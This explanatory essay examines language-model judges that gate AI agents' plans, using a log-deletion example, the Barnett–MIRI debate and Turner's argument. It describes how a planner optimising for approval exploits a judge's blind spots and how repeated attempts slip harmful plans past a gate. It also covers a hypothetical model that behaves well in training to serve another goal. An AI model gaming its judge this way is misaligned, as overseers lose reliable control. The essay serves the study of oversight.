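# Can a language model reliably judge whether a predicted outcome is good?

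## How a language model can be used to check a plan

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of existing text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let its output run a command on a server, change a file or send an email. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so there is reason to check a plan before the agent carries it out. One way is to predict the plan's outcome and then judge whether that outcome would be good. A person can make this judgment, but agents can propose actions faster than anyone can read them, so developers often use a language model instead.

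This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". In *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the general case as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where a judge J takes one or more candidates C and returns a result R, which may be a score, a ranking or a selection. The candidates are usually finished pieces of work, such as two chatbot answers. With a plan, the judge evaluates an outcome that doesn't exist yet, so it first needs a description of that outcome.

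### From plan to permission

That gives a chain of five parts. The *planner* is the AI system that proposes a plan or action. The *outcome predictor*, which researchers often call a world model, forecasts what the plan would cause. The *outcome description* is the text of that forecast. The *judge* is the language model that reads this text and returns a *verdict*, which can be a label such as "acceptable", a score or a probability. The *gate* is the rule that uses the verdict to allow the plan, refuse it or refer it to a person, and it can be a single line of ordinary code.

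*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) builds such a chain for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The predictor receives the current screen state, the proposed action, the user's task, the last few steps and a set of written safety policies. It writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen and a long-term forecast of, for example, whether the action advances the task or creates an irreversible obstacle. The model then lists the policies that this outcome would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk number r. An action passes the gate if r ≤ τ, where τ is a threshold that the designers set beforehand. If no proposed action passes, the planner receives the predicted risks as feedback and must try again.

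In this design, one model both forecasts and judges in response to a single prompt. Other designs separate the two roles. *EvoBelief* (2026) instructs its outcome predictor not to recommend or authorise anything, and includes a "critical unknown" field in the output where the predictor can report missing information.

A gate can also work without a written forecast. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for its coding agent. The judge reads the user's messages and the commands the agent proposes, and decides whether the user authorised them. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that it can't lead the judge to a bad decision. If the judge blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person decides. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, according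 to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a setting in which the planner receives the forecast as advice and may ignore it from one in which every eligible action has to pass a check before it runs. Only the second setting has a gate in the sense used here.

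### One plan and three sources of error

Suppose a company's server is running out of disk space and its owner asks an agent to fix the problem. The agent finds 30 gigabytes of old log files and proposes to delete them. Chen and colleagues also use log cleaning as an example, because the action seems reasonable when the agent takes it but causes damage later.

Logs are records of events on a computer, such as who signed in and which programs failed. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists their uses in organisations, including audits, forensic analysis, internal investigations and routine work such as tuning performance. Some records must also be kept for a required period. Deleting the files may therefore free some space but also destroy the audit trail, the record someone could later use to work out who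 did what.

The judge is given only a description of the predicted outcome. A short description might say, "Deleting the files will free 30 gigabytes and the server will keep running." A longer one might add, "Nobody will be able to trace sign-ins from before January." The correct judgment depends a good deal on whether that second sentence is included. The process can fail in three places.

The forecast may be wrong. Red Hat's *Why is space not being freed from disk after deleting a file* explains that when a file is deleted on Linux while a running program still has it open, the file disappears from the directory but its contents stay on the disk. The space is freed only when the program closes the file, which may take a restart. If a program still has the file open here, the short description is false. A judge that approves the plan because it would free 30 gigabytes may have reasoned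 well about an outcome that won't happen.

A description can also be true but incomplete. It might correctly say that deleting the logs frees space and the server keeps running, but omit the loss of the audit trail. The predictor may have missed this loss, or left it out when shortening a long forecast to two lines. A judge model trained on plenty of writing about servers might notice the omission, since some of that writing explains what logs are for. But the judge would then be doing part of the predictor's job, and its verdict would rest on a forecast that nobody wrote down or checked.

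Finally, the verdict itself may be bad. The judge might read the longer description, which is accurate and leaves out nothing important, and still approve the plan because it gives too much weight to the full disk. It can also wrongly reject a plan. Suppose the description adds that the company has archived copies of every file and that the required retention period is over. The judge might still reject the plan because "delete" and "audit" appear close together.

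These errors call for different tests. To find a wrong forecast, an engineer can run the command on a copy of the server and compare the result with the description. To find an omission, the engineer can give the judge a fuller description and see whether the verdict changes. To test the verdict alone, the engineer can give the judge a true and complete description and compare its answer with an agreed standard. Counting how many plans end well does not distinguish these errors, which can even cancel out, as when a judge rejects a harmful plan because of a consequence that the predictor made up. For a similar reason, Zhao and colleagues ask separately how a forecast enters the decision, whether it is reliable, and whether the planner really uses its content.

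### Missed harms and false alarms

Whatever the cause, the chain can end in two kinds of mistake. The judge can approve a harmful plan, which is a *missed harm* (a false negative), or reject an acceptable one, which is a *false alarm* (a false positive). The missed-harm rate is the share of harmful plans that the judge approves, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable plans that it rejects. Neither rate is enough to evaluate a judge on its own, because a judge could avoid all missed harms by rejecting every plan, or all false alarms by approving every plan.

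The designer has to choose between those extremes. Let p be the probability that a plan is harmful, M the loss from a missed harm and F the loss from a false alarm. Approving the plan has an expected loss of pM and refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − p)F, so refusing has the smaller expected loss whenever p is greater than F/(F + M). If losing the audit trail would be 99 times as bad as making the agent find another way to free space, the gate should refuse the plan whenever the probability of harm is above 1 percent. This calculation assumes that the model is well *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its verdicts are right.

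Anthropic's gate handles the trade-off in two stages. A quick first check is instructed to err on the side of blocking. A slower second check, which reasons step by step, then reviews whatever the first one flagged. The second check removes false alarms but also lets a few more dangerous actions through.

### Blocking, ranking and training

So far the verdict has served only to block or allow a plan. This requires an absolute answer from the judge, and a mistake affects the plan being judged. After a false alarm, the planner can try again if it has another plan to propose, but a missed harm lets the plan go ahead and do its damage.

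A verdict can also be used to rank plans. The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) learns to play games by comparing its available actions. For each one, a language model describes in words the state and reward that would probably follow. Ranking is less demanding than judging each plan separately in one respect, because a judge that overrates every plan by the same amount still gets the order right. People also find it easier to agree on an order. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) makes this point about Delphi, a model trained to give moral judgements. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their total consequences, and deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, can agree that running over four people to save one is worse than running over one to save four, even though they disagree about whether running over the one is acceptable. Plans can be ranked without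 settling that disagreement, which a gate would have to do. However, a ranking doesn't show whether any of the plans is acceptable, so a terrible plan can come first if the others are worse.

Ranking also makes some of the judge's errors matter more. Imagine a hundred ways to free disk space, one of which is harmful but mistakenly gets the highest score. If the planner proposes one of the hundred at random, the error matters one time in a hundred, but if the judge ranks them all and the agent takes the top plan, the agent chooses the harmful one every time. Ranking has increased the *selection pressure*, which is how strongly a search or a training process favours plans that score well with the judge.

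The pressure can be even higher when the verdict serves as a training reward. The planner produces many plans, the judge scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the planner so that high-scoring plans become more likely. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a related arrangement for automated AI research, in which a language model predicts how proposed experiments would turn out and the results of a few top-rated proposals go back into the records it predicts from. The reward there concerns experimental success, not moral goodness, but a verdict on desirability can be used in the same way. A mistake in the reward affects the planner at every update where it appears, and the resulting behavior can remain after the developers have fixed or removed the judge.

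### Desirable by what standard

Calling a verdict bad requires a standard to compare it with. At least four standards are possible, and they can give conflicting results on the same logs.

The most obvious standard is what most people would say. Delphi's developers trained it on roughly this standard, using 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations. The standard suits questions on which ordinary people have views, but most people have never thought about log retention, and many would probably see a year-old log file as clutter.

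Another standard is what experts would say. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reviews some tests of moral reasoning that score a model against a baseline from ethicists. For the logs, a security auditor seems more useful than an ethicist, but a storage engineer might give a different answer from the auditor, and somebody has to decide whose expertise counts. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, raises the same difficulty about AI systems that would learn by imitating a moral expert, since somebody first has to show that such a person exists and identify them.

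One could instead ask the people affected. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses whether only the user's preferences and well-being should count or other people's too, and in the log case other people's matter a lot. The owner wants the server to work, but a customer whose account was broken into last year may need the sign-in records without knowing they exist. Gabriel considers replacing people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they were rational and informed, which would help the customer. But Gabriel also points out that informed people can still have harmful preferences. For example, an employee who has been stealing data may want the logs deleted because they know what the logs contain.

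The last standard is what is actually good, and everyone in the story could be wrong about that. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist. Gabriel argues that studying what people do or believe can't settle what ought to be done, and that in practice an AI system can only align with some set of beliefs about value, not with value itself. Any test of a judge therefore has to use a stand-in, such as a survey of the public or a panel of auditors, and the same verdicts might agree well with the survey and badly with the panel.

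In working systems, this choice is often hidden in a document. For example, the policies that Chen and colleagues give their model record what somebody earlier decided was unacceptable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that an AI system in a particular role should be held to the norms for that role. For the log deletion, those would presumably be the norms of good system administration.

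### Predicting approval and giving a verdict

"Would the owner approve of this outcome?" and "Is this outcome acceptable?" are different questions. The answer to the first is a forecast about a person, which one can check by asking the owner. The answer to the second is the model's own verdict, which one can mark right or wrong only after picking a standard. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which uses dilemmas about whether to report somebody, adds a third question by asking models whether reporting is morally right, whether people report, and "Do you report?" A model can answer, without contradicting itself, that deleting the logs is wrong, that most administrators would do it, and that it would do it too.

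*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) suggests that developers build models that predict human approval and use them to guide and constrain AI systems. Drexler notes that predicting whether people would approve of an event is a separate task from predicting the event, which is the same distinction as the one between the judge and the outcome predictor. An approval model can correctly predict how the owner would react to the short description of the log deletion without predicting how the owner would react to the deletion itself. Drexler also proposes that when the model predicts that people would care about an outcome but can't predict whether they would approve, the AI system should ask them.

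### Where the model's judgements come from

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a general-purpose model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of human writing. Drexler quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that nearly all of this writing is about "people doing things, and other people having opinions about it", and points to court records, advice columns and fiction as sources of such opinions. To predict this text well, the model has to learn which events tend to draw praise or blame, even though nobody programs it with a list of good outcomes.

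Developers then train the model on feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and developers use these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which *JudgeStealer* (2026) defines as a function that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. They train the language model further to produce answers with high numbers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes the result as alignment with the standards these people apply, such as harmlessness, and argues that it doesn't recover any one person's preferences. Developers also write down principles and have a language model grade answers against them, which replaces some of the human comparisons.

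This process produces a reward model and a general-purpose model, and either can act as judge. A reward model usually outputs a score without an explanation, and its criteria come from its training data. A general-purpose model follows instructions in a prompt and can give reasons for its judgment. The developer can change its criteria by editing the prompt, for example by adding that sign-in records must be kept for two years.

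## The claim that language models already tell good outcomes from bad

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models were close to solving the problem of getting a computer to tell good outcomes from bad ones, which people in AI safety had long considered hard. His main evidence was GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and mostly did what users meant rather than what they literally typed. He expected that such models would soon judge whether an outcome was good about as reliably as a person. If he was right, developers can already use a language model to judge outcomes.

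Barnett addressed the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit co-founded by Yudkowsky that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Barnett thought GPT-4 should make them more hopeful. All three replied that it shouldn't, or not by much.

### The mother in the burning building

Yudkowsky had illustrated the problem in 2007 with a story. Your mother is inside a burning building, and you own a device that will bring about whatever outcome you specify. The device can't interpret English, so you have to give it a quantity, and you choose the distance between your mother and the centre of the building. The device increases that distance by making the gas main explode, and the blast throws her body into the street.

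You could add that she has to be alive, but then she might come out with terrible burns, because you forgot to mention that you also care about her health. If you add her health, the device may sacrifice a firefighter. Yudkowsky argued that a description of all the judgments you would make about such outcomes is finite but long, and that no short formula, such as "make people happy", can replace it.

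A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The *value identification problem*, as Barnett uses the term, is the problem of specifying a utility function that reflects human values closely enough for a machine to optimise it safely. Writing such a function by hand looks hopeless, and MIRI concluded in its technical agenda that a machine would have to learn the function.

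If you describe the gas main explosion to a language model in a sentence and ask whether this is what the wisher wanted, the model will answer no. This means nobody has to foresee the explosion when making the wish.

### What Barnett claimed

Barnett's argument depends on a distinction between a model that understands human values and a function that people can query. A model could understand human values very well and still be no use to anyone, because it might lie about them or not answer. To solve value identification, a system has to give the value of an outcome on request, in a form that people can read and other software can use. Barnett claimed that GPT-4 does roughly this, since a user can type in an outcome and get back a verdict.

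A participant in the discussion restated the argument in terms of how much code it takes to specify human values, and Barnett accepted the restatement as reasonably accurate. Let K(V) be the length of the shortest program that computes human values V from scratch. The burning building example suggests that K(V) is large. Let K(V | M) be the length of the shortest program that computes V when it can call a language model M. This could be tiny, since the program only has to prompt M to judge whether a described outcome is good and return the answer. But K(V | M) is that small only if M's answers match V, because otherwise the short program computes something other than V.

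Barnett claimed only that GPT-4's verdicts approached those of an average person for outcomes described in text, although he expected models that also handle images to fix most of the remaining errors soon. He said expressly that he wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values or that *alignment*, the general problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, is easy. *Inner alignment*, the part of that problem that involves getting a system to adopt the goal its developers chose, still seemed to him hard and unsolved.

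One sceptical reader questioned the evidence because developers had trained GPT-4 on human ratings, so one would expect its answers to please people whether or not its judgment holds up in unfamiliar cases. The reader granted that good answers were still some evidence for Barnett's claim, because bad ones would certainly have been evidence against it.

### Predicting what people will say

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought, at any time since 1996, that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, would struggle to predict what people approve of. People are part of the world, so a machine that models the world well enough will model them too. He thinks the hard part is getting a value into the machine's preferences, so that the machine acts on it. He compared progress on prediction to having very smooth ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, which help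 a little, although friction in the bearings was never the main obstacle.

Bensinger gave a reason why an AI system might predict well but have bad preferences. When a system has a false belief, reality "bites back", because the flaw that produced the belief will usually spoil other predictions too. A system with the wrong goal needn't fail at anything, and can be just as good at physics or at running a server. Another participant objected that developers choose what training punishes, so they could fill half the training examples with moral choices and penalize bad values too. Bensinger answered that a system with some unrelated goal might infer that good behavior in training served that goal, and would then receive the same reward as a system with the intended values.

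This argument is stronger against planners than against judges. A judge doesn't have to want good outcomes, because the gate blocks any plan that gets a bad verdict, whatever the model cares about. But the verdict does have to be an honest report of what the model has learned, and Barnett's definition requires this, since it excludes a model that might lie. In *All of Rob Bensinger's Comments + Replies*, Bensinger considers a related proposal to hand safety research to AI systems slightly more capable than people, and asks how anyone would know that such a system was being honest. He notes that checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing it, but only to a limited degree. A false verdict about a plan that no person understands would be much harder to spot than one about log files, which a system administrator can catch.

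Yudkowsky also doubted that a model's predictions of human moral talk are the right foundation. He would rather give a powerful system properties such as low impact and *corrigibility*, which is roughly a willingness to let people correct it. He thought the training text doesn't contain these values, because people don't have them. Somebody replied that people do write about these ideas, so a model can learn them from the text. That reply seems right for a judge, because a developer can write "prefer plans that are easy to undo" into the prompt, and the judge can apply that preference without having learned it from human behavior.

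### Everyday cases and strong optimisation

Soares objected that ordinary people's answers aren't enough, though he didn't dispute that GPT-4 could nearly match them. Suppose you need to drive Alice to hospital because she is in labour, but your car has a flat tyre. Nearly everyone would suggest calling an ambulance, and GPT-4's answer would be the same. According to Soares, the hard part of specifying values is finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", meaning that the results stay good even when a powerful system optimizes for them as far as it can.

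A concept that works well for judging one ordinary plan can give terrible results as a target. In the example of the full server's log files, a judge assessing one deletion might sensibly count complete records of who signed in as good. But a capable system given the goal of making the company's records as complete as possible might stop deleting anything, spend the budget on storage and start recording every keystroke in the building.

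Soares also recalled an older argument of Yudkowsky's about a system that is unsure whether its goal is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up to. In ordinary cases these are the same, so the system can't learn which is right from ordinary cases, however many it sees. It could find out by constructing an outcome that looks good to people but isn't. People would give it a thumbs-up, and the system would conclude that its goal was the thumbs-up. Testing a judge only on ordinary cases has the same problem, because a judge of real value and a judge of attractive descriptions would get the same score. A planner that searches for high-scoring plans is likely to find cases where the two judges differ.

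Barnett asked Soares whether, if ordinary people can't pick out concepts that are robustly worth optimising for, only extraordinary people can or nobody can. Soares answered that sufficiently careful people can do it indirectly, by pointing to a process for finding out what is good, such as asking what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. Yudkowsky's version of this idea is called *coherent extrapolated volition*.

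One could tell a powerful system to pursue whatever a language model would conclude after long reflection. Soares expects this to go much worse than telling it to pursue what careful people would conclude, because small flaws in how the model represents human reflection would compound into large differences in the conclusions. As an illustration, suppose each step of reflection goes right with probability 0.99 and nothing later repairs a mistake. The chance that a hundred steps all go right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

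Those numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are never corrected. People who think at length about ethics also make mistakes, and sometimes notice and correct them. Soares gave no measurements showing that a model would be worse at noticing. A gate where the model judges one deletion at a time doesn't require a hundred steps of moral reasoning, so the compounding argument applies mainly to much more ambitious uses of a model's judgment.

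Some of this disagreement is about the word "values". One reader of the exchange pointed out that Barnett meant roughly what people say when you ask them, while MIRI meant something closer to what they would want after idealised reflection. A survey can measure only what people say.

Barnett thought human-level judgment was a fair standard. He had some support from Yudkowsky, who had written that by "alignment" he meant getting a powerful AI not to kill everyone, not getting AI systems to settle dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. Soares replied that he wasn't asking for a better ethicist either. People draw on much more than their answers to dilemmas when they work out which futures are worth having, and a test made of dilemmas doesn't measure the rest.

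Barnett's standard looks reasonable for checking an agent's work on a server, because the company would be happy with a judge as good as a competent administrator. The case for Soares's standard gets stronger as the planner becomes more powerful and its plans become less like any that people have experience judging.

### Who predicted what

Much of the exchange was about MIRI's past views. Barnett argued that MIRI used to describe two difficulties, specifying a good objective and getting an AI to pursue it, and that GPT-4 had made the first look easier than MIRI expected. He cited a paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares described the scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture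 of AI and said the first thing to go wrong was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

The MIRI researchers said that Barnett had misread them. Bensinger quoted Soares's warning, in the abstract of his paper on value learning, that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act as intended. They said the broom example illustrated how hard it is, even for a small household task, to write down a preference over states of the world that a system can maximise without serious side effects, and was not about a machine misunderstanding the word "fill".

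Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to get as good with language as GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. But he denied that this made alignment easy, because MIRI had never thought poor language ability was what made alignment hard.

Both sides can quote the old texts in their support. Barnett himself said it doesn't much matter whether people at MIRI were mistaken ten years earlier. It doesn't matter at all to someone building a gate, who needs to know how useful a judge that answers questions is. Bensinger asked directly what anyone gains when a machine has human-level moral judgment, since plenty of people already have it.

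### Telephoning a stranger

The claim that human values now take only a few lines of code relies on the instruction "call GPT and ask it what's good". Bensinger pointed out that it takes just as little code to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers. Nobody thinks that this solves any part of alignment, and he added that calling a moral philosopher instead wouldn't help. He wanted to hear a specific way in which GPT-4 does better.

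Other participants answered that a telephone call fails mainly because the person who picks up is less intelligent than the superintelligence they would be trying to control, which needn't be true of another AI. They also argued that a language model inside the system can share the planner's context and be consulted on every decision. A stranger on the telephone doesn't know the background to your decision and couldn't take it all in if you tried to explain, and people are too slow to consult about everything. One participant compared consulting the model to calling somebody as smart as you who was plugged directly into your brain and could follow your train of thought.

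The point about consulting a model on every decision is a good one, because a gate needs huge numbers of new moral judgments. Bensinger himself had suggested that the extra benefit might be getting such judgments without hiring thousands of people to make them.

Sharing the planner's context with the judge can help or hurt. A judge that knows what the planner knows can see that the "old files" are sign-in records. But if the planner has overlooked that somebody still needs those records, a judge that relies on the planner's understanding of the situation will probably overlook it too. So a designer has to decide how much the judge should see. Anthropic, for example, withholds the agent's commentary from the judge.

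None of these answers shows that the model's verdicts are good. Someone who is available all day and knows every detail of your server can still be wrong about whether to delete the logs. Speed and context are worth a lot in practice, so Bensinger's comparison doesn't show that a judge adds nothing. But it does show that the shortness of the instruction is no evidence about the quality of the reply, which is a weakness in the description-length version of Barnett's argument. The strength of that argument depends entirely on the model's accuracy, which somebody has to measure.

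### Stating a preference and working for it

Researchers can test something close to Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting a value and having it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do better work to bring about outcomes that they consistently choose.

The researchers first asked seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, to choose between pairs of outcomes. There were four types of outcome: saving some number of people of a given religion, saving some number of people of a given nationality, saving some number of animals of a given species, and political policies. From each model's choices, the researchers estimated a utility u for each outcome, so that the probability of choosing outcome i over outcome j rises with uᵢ − uⱼ. The models' stated preferences were consistent enough that these estimates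 correctly predicted an average of 94.4 percent of held-back choices, and at least 88.9 percent for every combination of model and outcome type.

A model can judge outcomes consistently and still be wrong, for example if it ranks people of some nationalities above others. Zhou and Ackerman note that earlier work had found models with such rankings, which their developers never intended.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese into English. In each prompt, the researchers described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. They ran every task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two pieces of writing without seeing the promises, and the majority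 decided.

If the preferences worked as motives, the writing for preferred outcomes should have won more often. Over 8,400 pairs, it won 51.2 percent of the time, leaving out ties (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is consistent with chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models wrote no better when they could save 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. For the essays, letting the models reason before they wrote made no difference either.

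Zhou and Ackerman tested whether this result arose because the models were already doing their best or because the judges couldn't recognise better work. In some of the prompts, they directly asked the model to try hard. Writing from these prompts won 76.8 percent of comparisons, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling a model that it was "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2 percent. So the models could produce better work and the judges could recognise it, but the models' own preferences didn't affect the quality of their work.

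When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, however, the writing got worse and won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against writing for a competition with no stated cause. The researchers had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Some judgments of good and bad therefore do seem to affect how well a model works, at least where training has targeted them.

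The study supports Yudkowsky and Bensinger's point, which Barnett never denied, that a model can rank outcomes consistently without working towards the ones it ranks highly. A developer who finds that a model judges outcomes well therefore can't assume that it will avoid bad outcomes when it plans. The gate is still needed even when the same model does both the judging and the planning.

The evidence has limits, too. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, because of the cost, and they looked only at the quality of writing, which is just one of the things a preference could affect. They cite another study from 2026 in which models' preferences did predict the advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused. Zhou and Ackerman's own experiment measured effort, so it can't show whether the models' verdicts were right.

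### What would change their minds

Barnett asked his critics to name a kind of moral reflection or value specification that people can do and that models still won't be able to do by, for example, 2028. He also offered to work out a precise bet on whether models would soon distinguish valuable outcomes from others about as reliably as people do. His view would be wrong if people kept doing well at some task of this kind while models kept failing it.

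Soares replied that if the next generation of models were trained only on text from before 1990 and asked what superintelligent machines ought to do, he didn't expect them to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition without having read about it. If one did, that would be some evidence of deep and original thought about values. But Soares called the test only tangentially relevant and said that even a success wouldn't generally show that the AI's own conclusions were safe to build on. A wrong prediction would therefore count only slightly against his view.

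He has been more definite about alignment research in general. Bensinger quotes him as saying that he would be relatively impressed if researchers understood models well enough to predict precisely the abilities and quirks of the next generation before running it. Another sceptic in the exchange set a more modest test, writing that it would count for something if developers could build a language model that nobody can *jailbreak*, or trick into breaking its own rules, without adding separate filters on its inputs and outputs. That result is closer to what a gate needs, because a judge also reads text that may be written to mislead it.

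For the narrower question of whether to trust a judge, Barnett's bet is the most useful starting point. Researchers could give people and a model the same descriptions of outcomes and compare their mistakes. To meet Soares's objection, they could include descriptions of plans that another system had found by searching for a high score. If the model did clearly worse than people on ordinary descriptions, that would be evidence against Barnett's claim. If it did as well as people on both kinds of description, Soares would have to explain why the search had not made everyday judgment fail, as he expected.

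## The objection that a planner will exploit the judge's mistakes

Soares expected a powerful search for high-scoring plans to find some that look good but aren't. In 2022 Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, developed this worry into an argument against systems in which a planner's goal is to propose plans that a judge rates highly. Turner argued that such a planner is in effect looking for the judge's mistakes, because a plan that the judge overrates meets the goal as well as one that deserves its rating.

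### Wanting the rating

Turner compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. "Value-child" cares about working hard. "Evaluation-child" cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave the same way. As evaluation-child gets to know his mother, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve the gym. He then works a little less and spends more time there. A vastly more intelligent evaluation-child would look for whatever produces the highest rating, perhaps an extremely persuasive argument that has nothing to do with school.

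Something similar could happen on the server with the full disk. A planner whose goal is the company's welfare has a reason to avoid destroying the audit trail, but one whose only goal is a favorable verdict has a reason to avoid only the harms that will appear in the outcome description. It can get that verdict by finding plans whose harms the outcome predictor tends to miss.

Turner's argument applies only when a planner's main aim is to increase the rating, so it isn't an objection to evaluating plans. Suppose you think of five ways to spend the day with your brother and choose the one that sounds the most fun. You may choose badly, but if you realised that a plan only sounded fun, you would drop it. Someone whose sole aim was to find the plan they would rate as the most fun would keep it, because being fooled doesn't lower the rating.

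Turner thinks the problem is just as bad for simple goals, such as making diamonds or planting flowers, as for complicated ones like human values. If so, Barnett's evidence that language models know human values well doesn't help much, because the problem comes from how the planner uses the judge. Turner was about 95 percent confident that developers won't train a judge that is secure against a planner of equal intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even if the judge is somewhat smarter. Checking a plan is often easier than producing one, but Turner expects this advantage to disappear when the planner uses its knowledge of how the judge works to design the plan.

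### What the critics said

One critic replied that the same problem arises if developers try to give the planner good values directly. They might reward it for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, believing the diamonds were real, and end up with a planner that values pictures of diamonds. Or the mother might raise an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Every method uses information from people to select what the planner does, and strong selection for something slightly different from what people want can have bad results.

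Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, since a fanatic who loves pink diamonds and one who loves white diamonds will both make diamonds, and neither wants to be fooled about whether they have. The critic thought that whether imperfect values were good enough depended on how far the instilled values were from the intended ones, and the diamond example doesn't show that the distance will be small.

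Turner does seem right that a planner with roughly good values comes across the judge's mistakes only by accident, while a planner that optimizes for the judge's approval searches for them. The same gate can therefore work well with one planner and badly with another, even if its error rates on ordinary plans stay the same.

Another critic thought Turner was really objecting to simple judges that never change and look only at consequences. A judge could also mark a plan down for seeming suspicious, and developers could update the judge when they find mistakes. *MetaRubric* (2026) updates a judge in a similar way, revising its criteria during training in response to the errors of the model being trained. Whether updating is enough depends partly on speed. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, warns that a system may exploit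 its judge faster than people can correct the judge.

Critics also pointed out that people already evaluate proposals from applicants who want to impress them. Charitable funders, for example, know that some applications are misleading, so they check more carefully. Turner agreed that they should, but said that nobody designing a system from scratch would fill it with applicants who care only about pleasing the funder. One critic replied that searching for high-scoring plans may be too useful to give up, in which case somebody has to find out how to do it safely.

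### How searching selects for error

A simple mathematical model shows when the objection is serious. Each possible plan has a true value V, and the judge gives it a score S = V + E, where E is the judge's error. The model assumes that V and E are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The judge's errors then vary as much as the plans' true values, so it is a rather poor judge.

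The score has variance 2, and half of that comes from error. For a plan with score s, the expected true value is

E[V | S = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)) = s/2.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. Scores are √2 times as spread out, so the best of 100 plans scores about 3.5 on average, and the best of 10,000 scores about 5.4. In both cases, half of that average is error. Turner connects this to the *optimizer's curse*, which is that the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated.

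In this version, searching more widely is still worthwhile. The judge overstates the winning plan's value by 1.8 points after the smaller search and 2.7 after the larger one, but the plan's true value rises by the same amounts. A perfect judge would have picked plans worth 2.5 and 3.9, so searching with this poor judge still gets about 71 percent of the possible gain.

The result is very different if the judge occasionally makes a huge mistake. Suppose that for one plan in 1,000 the error comes from a normal distribution 50 times as wide, with everything else unchanged. The errors now have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than they would be under a single normal distribution.

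| Plans compared | Winner's average true value, ordinary errors | Winner's average true value, with rare enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.06 |

Most searches over 100 plans include no plan with an enormous error, so their results are much the same as before. A search over 10,000 plans includes about ten, of which about half are overrated. About 99 times in 100, the search picks one of these overrated plans. That plan's score is nearly all error, so on average it is hardly better than a plan picked at random. Searching a hundred times as many plans therefore removes nearly all the gain from searching, even though the judge scores 999 plans in 1,000 exactly as it did before.

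Real errors could be worse than this, because in the model error is unrelated to value. If the judge makes its biggest mistakes on plans with well-hidden harms, the winning plan may be much worse than a random one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes a related argument about training language models, that results depend on how accurate the reward is among the best outputs, and a judge's average accuracy can be a poor guide to its accuracy there.

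### From one verdict to thousands

A gate that blocks or allows a single plan applies little selection pressure, so the judge's mistakes occur at their ordinary rate. A planner that can keep trying has more chances to get a harmful plan through. If the judge misses 1 percent of harmful plans and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of k harmful attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, or about 3 percent for three attempts and 63 percent for a hundred. Anthropic's rule that a person decides after three blocks in a row therefore limits the search as well as helping an agent that is stuck. Real attempts aren't independent, though. A planner that keeps submitting the same idea will probably keep getting the same verdict, while one that learns from each refusal could succeed more often than it would with independent attempts.

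Ranking produces the whole selection effect at once, since the system always takes the top plan. Training takes the effect further. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), each training run had 300 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight answers per question, so a judge scored about 150,000 answers per run. Each step also made high-scoring kinds of answer more common, so the next step started with a model that was already more likely to produce them.

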